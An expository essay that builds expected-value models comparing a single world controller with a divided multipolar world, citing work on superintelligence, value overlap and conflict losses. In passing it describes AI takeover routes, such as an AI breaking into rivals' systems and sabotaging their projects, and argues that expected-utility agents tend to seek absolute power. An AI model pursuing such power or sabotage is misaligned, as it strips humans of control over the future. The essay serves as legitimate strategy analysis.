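# When would a single controller beat a divided world? Break-even conditions between breadth of values and losses to conflict

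## What is being compared?

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A multipolar future is one in which several independent powers with different values share control. Writers on the long-run future use these terms to classify how civilisation might turn out. Many powers can serve many value systems, but they may lose some of their resources to war, arming and threats. A single controller avoids much of that loss but serves only its own values. Simple expected-value models can show how bad the conflict would have to be, and how good the controller would have to be, before a singleton is the better outcome.

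### One power or several

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. His singleton's powers include preventing any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine. He allows that even a self-enforcing moral code would count if it spread everywhere and coordinated behaviour tightly enough. A singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain a great variety of people pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and steering it through elected representatives. An ordinary world government might not qualify, because if independent space colonies lay within its reach, it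 would be one power among several.

On Bostrom's account, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems. From the label, we can therefore infer that arms races can stop, but not how the resources will be used, which is the subject of most of the disagreement.

Advanced AI could produce a singleton if one company's system pulled ahead of all its rivals, broke into their computers and secretly sabotaged their AI projects. Whoever controls that system, perhaps a founder or an elected assembly, would then decide how to use everything civilisation can reach. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) points out that private property would survive only as long as the controller allowed it.

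In the multipolar picture, several states and companies each run AIs of roughly equal power. They trade, sign treaties, build weapons in case the treaties fail, and bargain over who gets which parts of the solar system and, later, which stars. Polarity here means the number of independent powers. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper, instead counts the superintelligences (AIs far more capable than people) that shape the future, which sometimes gives a different answer. By the definition used here, a thousand AIs under one world government's orders make a singleton, but two AIs serving rival states do not.

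### Why the choice arises

Nobody has ever held a singleton's power over the Earth, but AI could change this by giving someone a large enough lead. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* examines one route, an AI that improves itself. The leader pulls away only if the time its system takes to double its capability is much shorter than its lead over the nearest competitor. If training each successor takes three to six months, the essay's figure for current practice, a leader with a six-month lead gets through one or two rounds before its rival starts. The essay therefore leans weakly against a runaway lead, though it allows that an AI might learn new skills without a full retraining. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns of a different risk, that laboratories with superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. It finds no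 settled balance today between AI firms and the state.

The lead might also last. Past regimes fell to rivals, or changed when their rulers died and the successors wanted something else. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI could let people make binding commitments of indefinite length and shape the preferences of later generations, and a global government without competing states could keep its constitution for an extremely long time. Assadi adds in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that AI systems need not age, that their operators can copy them, and that the operators may be able to reset a system to an earlier state if its goals drift.

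If nobody gets such a lead, the powers have to coexist. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines conflict broadly as any outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning that another available outcome would leave at least one party better off and none worse off. This includes a war that a treaty could have averted and a stockpile of weapons that nobody ever fires. Handing decisions to AI agents does not guarantee more cooperation, and in some circumstances it could increase the speed and scale of conflict. Powers can also extort one another by threatening to damage whatever the victim cares about.

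Competition can do harm without any of this. Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competitive pressure leads to a world that almost nobody would have chosen, and offers the rise of agriculture as a precedent. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers. But farming fed more people per acre, larger populations tended to win fights over land, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed. A model that counts only fighting, arming and failed bargaining will miss this kind of harm unless the modeller assigns the divided world a lower value even at peace. Assadi thinks a world government could prevent this outcome, but so could strong coordination among separate powers or a strong advantage for defence over attack, both of which are compatible with a multipolar future.

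People who think about AI disagree about which branch is safer. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious...*, a post on the forum LessWrong (ASI means artificial superintelligence), argues that wide access to AI capable of inventing weapons puts those weapons within reach of the most vicious user, and that preventing this would take surveillance so complete that it would concentrate power anyway. The companion post, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few...*, replies that a lone ruler could shape the future in any way, including ways that other people find very poor. *Two AI Futures to Choose From* favours plurality, arguing that billions of people with powerful AI would check one another.

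Much of this depends on whether defence can keep up with attack. If it can, the well-behaved majority can contain one rogue AI, much as societies contain criminals; otherwise, one may be enough to do immense damage. Bostrom's worry about staking everything on one controller applies in either case. When one state among many stagnates, others overtake it, some of its people leave, and foreign ideas filter in, but none of these corrections happens under a bad singleton.

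### Scoring a future

Comparing the two futures requires scoring them by some moral view, called the evaluator's standard. A worthless future scores 0, the best use of all resources scores 1, and a harmful future scores below 0. There is no neutral standard. A devout traditionalist and a utilitarian will score the same future differently, so every figure in the comparison depends on the evaluator. "All resources" includes far more than the Earth's, because the models cover a period long enough for civilisation to settle other stars.

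The two ends of the scale are easy to grasp, but what would 0.3 mean? MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, collects a series of essays that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, written with Fin Moorhouse, and that essay answers with gambles. It puts extinction at 0 and the "best feasible future" at 1, where the best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The score of any other future F is then the probability p at which the evaluator is indifferent between two offers:

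- F for certain;
- a chance p of the best feasible future, and extinction otherwise.

A future scores 0.3 if the evaluator considers it exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. The method needs an evaluator who can rank any two prospects and does so consistently. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that some reasonable moral views don't provide such a ranking.

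Expected value is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If a singleton has a 20% chance of scoring 0.9 and an 80% chance of scoring 0.05, its expected value is 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22. By this measure, it is slightly better than a divided world that is certain to score 0.2.

The scores already include the evaluator's attitude to risk, so preferring the singleton here need not be reckless, even though it will probably turn out badly. Someone who would hate to gamble a decent future will have given that future a high score, and the average will reflect it. The danger of relying on a single controller therefore needs no separate penalty, because it is already counted in the probability that the controller is bad and the score the world gets in that case.

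Evaluators also differ in how much they care about quantity. Under linear values, twice the resources produce twice the value. For example, a utilitarian who adds up everyone's wellbeing values two galaxies of flourishing people twice as much as one. Under diminishing returns, each further unit of resources adds less value than the one before. Someone who mainly wants a happy, peaceful solar system gets nearly everything they want from one star and gains little from a second galaxy. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, suggests that self-interested desires usually have rapidly diminishing returns, while the returns to altruistic desires diminish more slowly or stay linear. Some self-interested desires are also linear, such as a ruler's desire for ever more shrines to their own image.

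### A narrow target

*No Easy Eutopia* claims that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the attainable value, unless people deliberately aim for the best outcome. Moorhouse and MacAskill test this against what they call a common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion happy and free people live without war on a restored Earth or beyond it. Even that future could lose most of the attainable value, for instance by using only a small fraction of the available resources or by giving digital minds far worse lives than they could have had.

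Their toy model shows how one flaw can do so much damage. In it, the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is 0.5 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.03. Only about one future in a thousand reaches 0.48, so the average future has roughly a fifteenth of the value of an exceptionally good one.

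That result depends heavily on the five factors being independent. If one underlying cause, such as good institutions, moved them all together, the average product would be one sixth, about five times as high. One sixth is still low, so the general lesson holds, but the exact number shouldn't be given much weight.

The case is strongest for linear values. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that civilisation could affect 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Reaching the other galaxies would not be enough either, because the best uses of matter and energy probably produce far more value per unit than almost any other use. A linear evaluator therefore needs most of the resources to go to a very specific use.

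Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most evaluators with diminishing returns are not much easier to please than linear ones. If an evaluator puts a ceiling on the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution is so small by comparison that it covers only a short stretch of the value curve. A short stretch of a curve is nearly straight, so this evaluator behaves like a linear one in practice. If the ceiling applies instead to the difference humanity makes, an evaluator who subtracts bad things from good ones before applying it is fairly easy to satisfy. But one who applies a ceiling to the good things and counts the bad ones separately may consider a star-spanning civilisation spoiled if as little as one part in 10²² of its resources goes to bad uses.

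Moorhouse and MacAskill find the separate count more natural, partly because under the joint count a tiny shift in the balance between good and bad can turn a future as bad as extinction into a nearly ideal one. This objection is fair, but it is about moral theory and is easier to resist than the point about galaxies.

A narrow target can still be hit if people aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, as Forethought notes, but aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, below 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he now says 5% to 10%. This is one person's judgement, and the change in his estimate suggests how uncertain such numbers are.

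However, the level matters less than it might seem for the choice between one controller and many. A lone controller will probably aim at something other than the evaluator's narrow target, and so will most of the powers in a divided world. Both futures therefore score low. Suppose one evaluator expects 0.02 from a singleton and 0.05 from a divided world at peace, while a more optimistic evaluator expects 0.2 and 0.5. Although their estimates differ tenfold, both think the singleton is worth two fifths as much as the peaceful divided world. They can therefore agree on which option to prefer, because this ratio determines what share of its value the divided world can lose to conflict before the two options are equally good.

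This works only if the target's narrowness reduces both scores by the same proportion, which it may not. A singleton whose controller shared the evaluator's values could devote all its resources to the target, whereas in a divided world the people with those values would hold only part of the resources. The ratio is also not a useful guide if either score can be negative, as it might be if powers carried out their threats.

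### Grounds the scores leave out

All of this concerns how good a future is, but people also object to concentrated power for reasons unrelated to results. Someone who lives under a ruler they never accepted and cannot remove has a complaint even if the ruler governs well. *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) includes legitimacy, accountability and non-domination (roughly, that nobody is subject to another's unchecked power) among the conditions a superintelligent authority would have to meet. MacAskill says that the *Better Futures* series leaves aside whether a great future requires a just or legitimate process as well as a good result.

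Rights and fairness raise the same difficulty. An evaluator who cares about them can write them into the standard, so that an unfree or unfairly divided world scores lower, but a destructive enough war could then outweigh them. Alternatively, the evaluator can treat them as limits on what anyone may do, which rules out some routes to a singleton regardless of how the resulting world scores. A world republic that every nation ratified might score the same as a company that seized control in a week, but only the company would violate such a limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly hold that someone can think a gamble has the better expected outcome, and even hope for it, while thinking it very wrong to take that gamble on behalf of everyone else.

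## When does a single controller come out ahead in the simplest model?

Once an evaluator has scored the two futures, comparing them takes one line of algebra. Let M be the value that a divided world would have if conflict cost it nothing. Let c be the conflict loss, the fraction of M that fighting, arming and failed bargaining destroy, so that (1 − c)M remains. Let S be the expected value of a future under a singleton, averaged over who the controller might be. The singleton is better when

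S > (1 − c)M.

Setting the two sides equal and solving for c gives the break-even conflict loss:

c* = 1 − S/M.

Suppose M = 0.6 and S = 0.3. Then c* = 1 − 0.3/0.6 = 50%. If conflict destroys 40% of the divided world's value, 0.36 remains, and the evaluator should still prefer the divided world. If it destroys 60%, only 0.24 remains, and the singleton is better. Other scores give these break-even losses:

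| | S = 0.1 | S = 0.3 | S = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = 0.3 | 67% | 0% | below zero |
| M = 0.6 | 83% | 50% | 17% |
| M = 0.9 | 89% | 67% | 44% |

If the result is below zero, the evaluator prefers the singleton even if the powers never fight. Modest disagreements about the singleton's value can greatly change how much loss an evaluator would accept. With M at 0.6, an evaluator who puts S at 0.3 would accept losing half the divided world's value before preferring the singleton, but one who puts S at 0.5 would accept losing only a sixth.

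*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* defines conflict broadly enough to include legal disputes, the depletion of a shared natural resource and a race to the bottom on legislation, as well as war and arming. All of these can count towards c. But the paper's definition depends on what the parties want, whereas c is a loss by the evaluator's standard. If two powers fight over resources that both would have spent on things the evaluator considers worthless, the evaluator loses nothing, however destructive the war is.

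S needs no similar deduction because it is an average over futures as they would actually turn out. A singleton that spends half its resources on secret police already gets a lower score.

### A good controller or a bad one

A single figure for S hides the main uncertainty, which is who ends up in charge. The simplest way to bring this in is to allow two kinds of controller. With probability p, the controller shares the evaluator's values and the future is worth g. Otherwise, the controller has other values and the future is worth b. Then

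S = pg + (1 − p)b.

The singleton is better when this exceeds (1 − c)M. Solving for p gives the chance of a good controller that the evaluator needs:

p > ((1 − c)M − b)/(g − b).

If M = 0.6, c = 0.2, g = 0.9 and b = 0.05, the divided world is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 after conflict. The required chance is then (0.48 − 0.05)/(0.9 − 0.05) = 0.43/0.85, or about 51%.

This is close to even because moving from the divided world to a good controller gains 0.42, while moving to a bad one loses 0.43. More conflict lowers the chance of a good controller that the evaluator needs, but not very quickly. The evaluator needs a 65% chance if there is no conflict, and still needs 29% if conflict destroys half of the divided world's value.

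Real controllers would not come in only two kinds, but the formula is still exact if g is the average score under all controllers who share the evaluator's values and b is the average under all the others. As an average, g might be less than 1, because even a ruler with the right values could make an early mistake that nobody can reverse.

Estimating b matters as much as estimating p. If a bad controller's future were worth 0.3 instead of 0.05, the required chance would fall from 51% to 30%. At 0.48 or more, even a bad controller would match or beat the divided world. If even a good controller's future were worth less than 0.48, no chance would be high enough.

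Where b falls in this range depends on who takes control. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* suggests that people willing to seize the world are more likely than average to be narcissistic, manipulative and callous, and that some might act out of sadism or revenge. It also notes that a ruler whose position is secure has fewer practical reasons to mistreat anyone. It expects that an AI which seized power might waste large parts of the future and still create a lot of value by human standards. An evaluator who accepts this could set b well above 0.05 for an AI that training had made partly decent, and below zero for a vengeful human. The selection of ruthless people also lowers p, though how far is an empirical question.

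### When other people's values partly overlap

So far M, g and b are separate numbers, so an evaluator can choose them inconsistently. For example, an evaluator might assume that a divided world goes fairly well because most people's goals are decent, but that a ruler with those same goals would produce almost nothing of value. Both assumptions are about how good the world is when people with other values use its resources, so both should use the same number.

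That number is the value overlap θ, which is how much a resource is worth by the evaluator's standard when someone with other values uses it, as a fraction of its worth in its best use. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives an example in which Alice wants to own as many books as possible, while Bob buys books only because being well read is useful to him. Bob still spends some of his money on books, but he buys far fewer than Alice would with the same money. If he buys a tenth as many, and Alice is the evaluator and counts every book, then θ is 0.1.

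Now let w be the power share, the fraction of a divided world's resources held by those who share the evaluator's values. They put their share to its best use, and everyone else's resources are worth θ per unit, so

M = w + (1 − w)θ.

Under a singleton, everything goes to its best use with probability p and is otherwise worth θ per unit, so

S = p + (1 − p)θ.

This is the two-outcome model with g = 1 and b = θ. To find the break-even chance of a good controller, rewrite S as θ + p(1 − θ) and M as θ + w(1 − θ). The singleton is better when

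θ + p(1 − θ) > (1 − c)(θ + w(1 − θ)).

Subtracting θ from both sides and dividing by 1 − θ gives the threshold:

p* = (1 − c)w − cθ/(1 − θ).

The first term is the share that the evaluator's allies would have left after conflict. The second is a correction for the other powers' resources, which also have some value to the evaluator and which conflict also destroys. If the evaluator's allies hold a fifth of the resources (w = 0.2) and conflict destroys a tenth of the value (c = 0.1), the results are:

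| Overlap θ | Divided world at peace | Divided world after conflict | Bad controller | Chance of a good controller needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | below zero |

In the last row, even a bad controller is better than the divided world, so the evaluator should accept any controller. With these values of w and c, that happens once θ passes about 0.64. When other people would use resources nearly as well as the evaluator's allies, avoiding the waste matters much more than who is in charge.

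With no conflict (c = 0), the threshold becomes p* = w, whatever the overlap. A linear evaluator values a 20% chance of controlling everything the same as a guaranteed 20% of everything. If a lottery awarded the world to one of the powers, with odds proportional to their resources, p would equal w and any loss to conflict would make the lottery better than division. The case for a divided world in this model therefore depends on p being lower than w.

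One reason to expect that it would be is the selection of ruthless people just described. Another is that w measures resources rather than people, and a small group can end up with a large share of the resources that matter. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* contains the closest published model to this overlap model, a toy model credited to MacAskill. In it, most people are content with the Milky Way and its neighbourhood, so the few who want the distant galaxies can buy them cheaply. Of those few, B have the right values and R have incompatible ones. The future is then worth B/(R + B), which is the same as w when θ = 0 and nobody fights.

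Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* guesses that if one in N people has the right altruistic values, about ten in N people with roughly linear values do. Suppose everyone else leaves the distant galaxies to the people with linear values, so that w is about 10/N. If a random member of the population became the sole ruler instead, p would be only 1/N. With θ = 0, the break-even conflict loss is then 1 − 1/10 = 90%, regardless of N. The tenfold figure is rough, and it could shrink if great wealth gave many more people a use for galaxies. But the example illustrates how much worse a random ruler can be than a division in which people leave the resources they don't want to those who do.

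Overlap reduces this advantage quickly. If w is still 0.2 but p is 0.1, the controller is half as likely to share the evaluator's values as a random unit of resources in the divided world. The break-even conflict loss is then 50% when θ = 0, 8% when θ = 0.5 and 1% when θ = 0.9. An evaluator who thinks most people's values are roughly fine should therefore worry about even small conflict losses, though people with similar values may also have less to fight about.

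Forethought doubts that today's wide agreement that health, wealth and autonomy are good will last, so this agreement may not indicate a high θ. These goods are useful for almost any purpose, so people with different ultimate aims can all support them while they are scarce. Once everyone has plenty, those aims lead people to want different things. For example, a life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which is a poor result for someone who values satisfying preferences. Even two classical utilitarians, who both think the best outcome is the one with the most pleasure minus pain, might disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

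Overlap probably won't fall to zero, because almost any large project involves acquiring knowledge, building things and satisfying somebody's preferences. If any of these is valuable in itself, other people's futures are worth something. Still, if advanced technology has optimised a future for specific aims, a model of that future should use a lower θ than present-day agreement suggests.

Some people expect the opposite, that values will converge as people reflect with the help of better advisers. Forethought found that a surprising number of readers of early drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is truly valuable and then pursuing it. In the model, this belief means setting p close to 1, which makes a singleton an easy choice if conflict is at all likely. Forethought rejects this belief, partly because a ruler who learned the correct view might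 not want to act on it.

### The answer depends on who asks

Suppose five powers with different values each hold a fifth of the resources, with θ = 0.5 between any two of them. By its own standard, each power scores a peaceful division at 0.6, a world under its own rule at 1 and a world under any rival's rule at 0.5. Each would therefore most like to be the singleton itself, but prefers the division to a rival's rule.

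For a would-be controller, p = 1, so S = 1. Since M cannot exceed 1, the break-even conflict loss 1 − 1/M is zero or less. A would-be controller with linear values therefore prefers their own rule even to a world without conflict, before counting any losses from taking power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a similar result for any agent that maximises expected utility, meaning one that picks the option with the best average outcome by its own measure. Absolute power is the best position such an agent could be in. Most such agents will be tempted to seek it unless their prospects without it are already very good or they would lose a great deal by seeking it.

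Some powers gain much more than others from ruling alone. The linear power in the example gains 0.4 by moving from a peaceful division to its own rule. A power that mainly wants a quiet and comfortable life might get 99% of what it wants from its fifth of the resources, and would gain only 0.01. It would still rank its own rule first, but a small risk of failure would deter it.

An outsider cannot set p to 1. If the outsider expects the eventual ruler to share their values with probability 0.1, and their allies hold a fifth of the resources, then S is 0.55 and the break-even conflict loss is 8%. If they are sure that the ruler will not share their values, S is 0.5 and the break-even loss is 17%. So a would-be ruler and an outsider can agree on every fact about war, treaties and weapons and still reach opposite conclusions. A leading AI company's preference for a world under its own control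 is little evidence to outsiders of how dangerous conflict would be, because a company with linear values would prefer that world even if conflict were impossible.

Outsiders could try to solve this by seeking power themselves, but they would gain very little in an example from Forethought. Someone holds a billionth of all power in a world where people's values never converge, and the future is on track to achieve one hundred-millionth of the value it would have if this person controlled everything. If a lifetime of successful power-seeking multiplied their power by a hundred, that fraction would rise to only about a millionth.

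For a world in which values do converge broadly, Forethought supposes an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of its potential if humanity survives. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would then also be worth about one part in a million, and Forethought thinks a person who devoted their life to it could do more than that. So for almost everyone, the work that helps if values converge does more good than a bid for personal power. But Forethought notes that the comparison could come out differently for somebody able to multiply their power enormously. The head of a company with a large lead in AI might be such a person.

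Even a would-be controller might have reason to set p below 1. Suppose they judge the future by the values they would hold after long and careful thought, rather than by what they want now. Whether their rule would serve those values depends on whether they would do that thinking and then act on it. Forethought suspects that many people would dismiss such reflection as senseless, assume that it would not change their minds, or see the person they would become as undesirably alien. If a ruler expects to behave like this, their rule might be worth much less than 1 by the values they would hold after reflection.

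### Assumptions behind the arithmetic

The two-outcome formula works with any scores, but the overlap model assumes linear values. Under diminishing returns, a guaranteed fifth of everything can be worth much more than a one-in-five chance of the whole, so the rule that p must exceed w no longer holds. Forethought makes the same assumption in its work on moral diversity, and thinks diminishing returns would probably strengthen the case for many powerholders.

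The overlap model also leaves out deliberate trade. Each group uses its resources independently, so M is the sum of the parts. If groups could agree on uses that serve several sets of values at once, M would be higher and so would the break-even conflict loss.

The conflict loss c is fixed in this model, regardless of how many powers there are or how far their values differ. This simplifies the algebra but is unlikely to be true. It especially affects the overlap results, because raising θ while holding c at 10% assumes that near-allies lose as much to conflict as bitter enemies do.

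In the overlap model, the worst possible use of a resource has zero value. Torture, a threat carried out or a cruel ruler would break this assumption, whether under a single controller or in a divided world.

Finally, the model assumes that moving to a single controller causes no losses. It compares a world already under one controller with a world already divided. In practice, someone has to try to take control, and the attempt may fail, start the war it was meant to prevent, or both.

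## Does dividing control among many value systems raise expected value?

For an evaluator with linear values, a guaranteed tenth of the future is worth the same as a one-in-ten chance of all of it. Both have an expected value of 0.1 if everyone else's use of resources is worth nothing, whether the other nine tenths belong to one rival or to a thousand. Dividing control therefore makes the outcome more predictable without changing its expected value.

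In the overlap model, this is the case where the chance of a good controller equals the power share (p = w), so any loss to conflict favours the gamble on a single controller. Trade between the powers could change this, and so could any reason to expect p to be lower than w.

How close p is to w depends on how the powers divide the resources. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) argues that factions that settle instead of fighting will divide resources roughly according to each side's chance of winning. A faction with a 10% chance of victory would then get about a tenth of the resources, so w would be about equal to p.

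If the division follows current resources instead, p and w can differ. *The polarity problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, mentions a formula from the economics of conflict. It raises each side's resources to some power m, and a side's chance of winning is its share of the total. If m is 1, p equals w. If m is 2, a side with a fifth of the resources wins with probability 0.2²/(0.2² + 0.8²), or about 6%. Its break-even conflict loss is 71%, because keeping a fifth in peace is worth much more to it than a 6% chance of everything. The side with the other four fifths would win 94% of the time, so it would prefer a winner-takes-all contest even to a perfect peace.

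### One AI or a crowd of them

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue for a multipolar future mainly through a thought experiment. Suppose each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that it shares humanity's values. If a single AI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned. If many AIs coexist, about a tenth of them are aligned. They think humanity is more likely to survive in the second case, because the aligned AIs would be on its side.

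A linear evaluator would score these two futures the same. The preference comes from judging them by humanity's chance of survival, which does not rise in proportion to the power of humanity's allies. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that humanity may survive as long as a "critical mass" of the AIs are aligned. Beyond that point, more allies add little to the chance of survival.

The argument therefore depends on how large the critical mass is. If ten AIs each have an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the probability is 65% that at least one is aligned, 26% that at least two are, and 7% that at least three are. Ten AIs are then safer than one if humanity needs one or two allies, but more dangerous if it needs three. The difference is much larger with a hundred AIs, where there is a 98% chance that at least five are aligned but only a 0.2% chance that at least twenty are.

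These figures assume that each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. If every laboratory used the same training method, and it worked either for all of them or for none, there would be a 10% chance that every AI was aligned and a 90% chance that none was. Having many AIs would then carry the same odds as having one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise that a more varied population might make it harder for one AI to disable all its rivals, but might also make it harder to align all the AIs using the same strategy.

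Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also suggest that humanity could have influence even if most of the AIs were misaligned, much as small states do by joining coalitions. This would require the AIs to keep their agreements, but the models in the rest of the paper assume that AIs will not avoid conflict by bargaining. A weaker AI has no reason to make concessions to a stronger one that would still gain by attacking afterwards. If that is right, it is hard to see why a stronger AI would keep its promises to humans. They allow, however, that a leader with much to gain from trade might have a reason to honour a deal.

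Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's largest concession is that a one-time gamble on a single AI could be safer if persistent conflict among many AIs is likely enough. Even if many of the AIs were aligned, they might fight a long and inconclusive war that kills humanity as a bystander. Under the break-even formula, scored by human survival, if a critical mass is certain to be present, the war would have to kill humanity more than 90% of the time before the 10% gamble became better. If humanity needs two allies among ten AIs, the threshold is 62%.

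Even when the crowd is much safer, a linear evaluator may gain nothing from it. Suppose that under the crowd humanity is certain to survive and its allies hold a tenth of the resources. The chance of survival is then 100%, compared with 10% under the gamble, but both options are worth 0.1. Someone who wants as many galaxies as possible put to the best use should therefore be indifferent, though someone who mostly wants humanity to survive and live well should strongly prefer the crowd.

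### How much conflict diminishing returns can justify

A critical mass is a sharp threshold, but most diminishing returns are more gradual. We can model them simply by setting the value of a fraction x of all resources to xᵃ, where a is between 0 and 1. At a = 1, value is linear in resources. At a = 0.5, value is the square root of resources, so four times the resources are worth only twice as much.

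Suppose n powers hold equal shares, the evaluator shares the values of one of them, and what the others do with their resources is worth nothing to the evaluator. At peace, the divided world is worth

M = (1/n)ᵃ = n^(−a).

If one of the powers becomes a singleton and each is equally likely to be the one, then

S = 1/n.

The break-even conflict loss is

c* = 1 − S/M = 1 − n^(a−1).

So far, c has been a loss of value. Wars destroy resources, and under diminishing returns the two are no longer the same. If conflict destroys a fraction d of everyone's resources, the evaluator's allies keep (1 − d)/n, and the break-even point is where ((1 − d)/n)ᵃ = 1/n. Solving for d gives

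d* = 1 − n^(−(1−a)/a).

With four powers and a = 0.5, a quarter of the resources is worth 0.5 to each power by its own standard, while a one-in-four chance of everything is worth 0.25. Conflict would have to destroy half the value of the divided shares to make the gamble equally good. The break-even loss of resources is 75%, which leaves each power with a sixteenth of the original total, worth 0.25.

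| Number of equal powers | a = 0.9, loss of value | a = 0.9, loss of resources | a = 0.5, loss of value | a = 0.5, loss of resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 7% | 29% | 50% |
| 4 | 13% | 14% | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 21% | 23% | 68% | 90% |

The break-even loss rises with the number of powers because the chance of winning everything shrinks faster than the value of an equal share. But more powers might also fight more, and the formulas don't predict how much conflict there will be.

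Tomasik imagines two ideologies racing to control the first artificial general intelligence. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if most habitats disappear. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so an even race has an expected value of 50 for each. A compromise could protect the large animals and species diversity that the ecologists care about most, while removing many insects that they would hardly miss. Tomasik guesses that this might be worth about 60 to each side. The break-even conflict loss would then be 1 − 50/60, or about 17%, though the compromise's advantage comes partly from trade and partly from diminishing returns.

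If value instead grows faster than resources, a gamble on controlling everything is better than a guaranteed share of the same expected size, even without any conflict. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this person a quarter of the maximum value, while a 50% chance of all of it would give half in expectation. Tomasik thinks such people are rare. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the view very implausible, partly because anyone who held it would accept a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly faster.

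It is harder to say how many evaluators have strongly diminishing returns. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that evaluators whose returns diminish only over the value of the whole universe behave almost like linear ones. Suppose an evaluator takes the square root of all the good in the universe, to which humanity can add at most 1%. Half of humanity's resources would then produce 50.06% of the possible gain, compared with 71% if the square root applied to humanity's contribution alone. With two powers, the break-even loss of value would fall from 29% to about 0.1%. Diminishing returns can therefore justify much conflict only if they apply to what humanity achieves.

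Many people probably have values like that. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia in the solar system and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction. Under linear values, the gamble is vastly better. Someone who finds that conclusion absurd may not have linear values, or may think it would be wrong to take the gamble.

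Even a classical utilitarian might get diminishing returns from resources for practical reasons. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention the possibility of creating infinite value. A utilitarian who wanted to maximise the chance of this would try the most promising method first and spend any further resources on less likely ones. They leave this case for later research, but point out that this utilitarian would still need the future to go in a very unusual way.

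### A ruler who shares

Diminishing returns also let a ruler give the loser much more value than the ruler gives up. With two equal powers and a = 0.5, a ruler who keeps everything gets a value of 1 and leaves the loser with 0. If the ruler gives away 10%, the ruler still gets √0.9, or about 0.95, and the loser gets √0.1, or about 0.32.

If either side would share in this way, an evaluator who supports one of them expects

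S = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.63.

The peaceful division is still worth √0.5, or about 0.71, so the break-even loss falls from 29% to 11% in value and from 50% to 20% in resources. Even a gift of 1% would lower the break-even loss of value to 23%. With four powers, a ruler who divided 10% equally among the three losers would lower the break-even loss of value from 50% to 25%.

The advantage that diminishing returns give a divided world shrinks, but doesn't disappear, when a single ruler shares with others. A bad ruler's world is much less bad if the ruler leaves others a comfortable share, but few people who already had a comfortable share would be willing to risk everything for total control.

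How much a ruler's gift helps depends on how much value the ruler loses and the recipient gains. If both have linear values, a ruler who gives away 10% of the resources loses exactly as much as the recipient gains, so the average over who wins doesn't change. Gifts do the most good when the two sides want very different amounts. Forethought describes an arrangement in which people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and total utilitarians get every other reachable galaxy, which leaves both groups close to the best future they could have. Forethought presents this as a trade, but a ruler from either group could also grant it, and a utilitarian ruler would give up only one galaxy in 20 billion by doing so.

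*Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on AI and cooperation, gives a reason to expect restraint before anybody has won. It uses a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling of resources adds the same value, and assumes that AI multiplies the world's resources a thousandfold. If two parties who each hold half today share equally, each becomes 1,000 times richer. A party that took 90% would become 1,800 times richer, but on the logarithmic scale that gain is only about 9% larger. If resources grew by only 50%, taking 90% would more than double a party's gain, which might well be worth fighting for.

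The essay's argument supports peaceful division as much as generous rule, since powers that gain little from taking more have less reason to fight. But the argument depends on the resources the decision-maker starts with. On a logarithmic scale, moving from 50% to 90% adds the same amount of value however large the total is, and it looks small only compared with the thousandfold gain. The essay acknowledges this and assumes that the parties in effect make a single decision from today's position. A ruler who already had the thousandfold gain could be just as tempted to take the rest as someone dividing today's resources.

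A ruler also has no reason to give away a share just because doing so would sacrifice little. In a divided world, a power can defend its share to some extent, but under a singleton everyone else's share depends on the ruler's goodwill. The essay treats the desire for power over others as an unsolved problem, and a ruler with that desire might refuse to give up even the smallest independent territory. If only half of the possible rulers would give away 10%, the break-even loss of value in the two-power example would be 20% instead of 11%.

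### When the evaluator is unsure what is right

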